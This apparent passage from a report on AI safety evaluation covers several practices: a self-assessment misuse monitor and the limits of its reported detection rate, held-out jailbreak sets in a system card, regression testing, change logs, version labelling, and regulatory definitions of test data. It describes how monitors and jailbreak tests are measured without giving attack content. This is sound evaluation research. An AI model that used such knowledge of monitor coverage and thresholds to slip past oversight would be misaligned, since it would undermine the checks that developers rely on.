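Some developers already publish several of these items. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. At an operating point with a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

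The 78% measures the monitor's agreement with a stronger classifier. If the stronger classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful conversations, the monitor catches 702 of those 900 and could catch any number of the other 100. Its true detection rate could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. Having people label a random sample of the conversations that neither system flagged would narrow this range.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks written by models that OpenAI had told to break earlier GPT models. For half of the prompts, OpenAI used an attacking model that had produced no training data. This is much like keeping attack families apart, and that half is the better guide to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals and acknowledges that the older models score lower partly because the attacks were designed against them, so the comparison favors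 the new model.

OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on the model without its production classifiers, so they measure the model's own refusals and provide little evidence about any classifier threshold. Separately, OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods as regression tests and runs new rounds of automated attacks. It warns that most scores from earlier system cards are not directly comparable because policies, graders and datasets have changed.

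The card also has a dated change log worth copying. On September 9, six days after publication, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training. On September 22 it corrected health results that a configuration error had affected, and added results on updated versions of some alignment tests. A similar log would give the company in the example most of what it would need to record each reading of its test.

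Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the results come from the final versions of the models unless it states otherwise. It identifies whether each test used the version with safeguards, and names exceptions such as biology tests on an earlier version with its safeguards removed. Readers can then tell which system a result describes, even though retraining and urgent fixes make this harder.

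Rules on held-out data also exist outside the companies. The EU's AI Act (2024) defines validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings, and testing data as data used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. The US standards agency NIST, in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), asks organisations to document their test sets and metrics. Anthropic states in its system card that its compliance framework covers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's law on frontier AI. The AI Act's definitions separate tuning from testing, as the example does, but either a random or a dated split would satisfy them.
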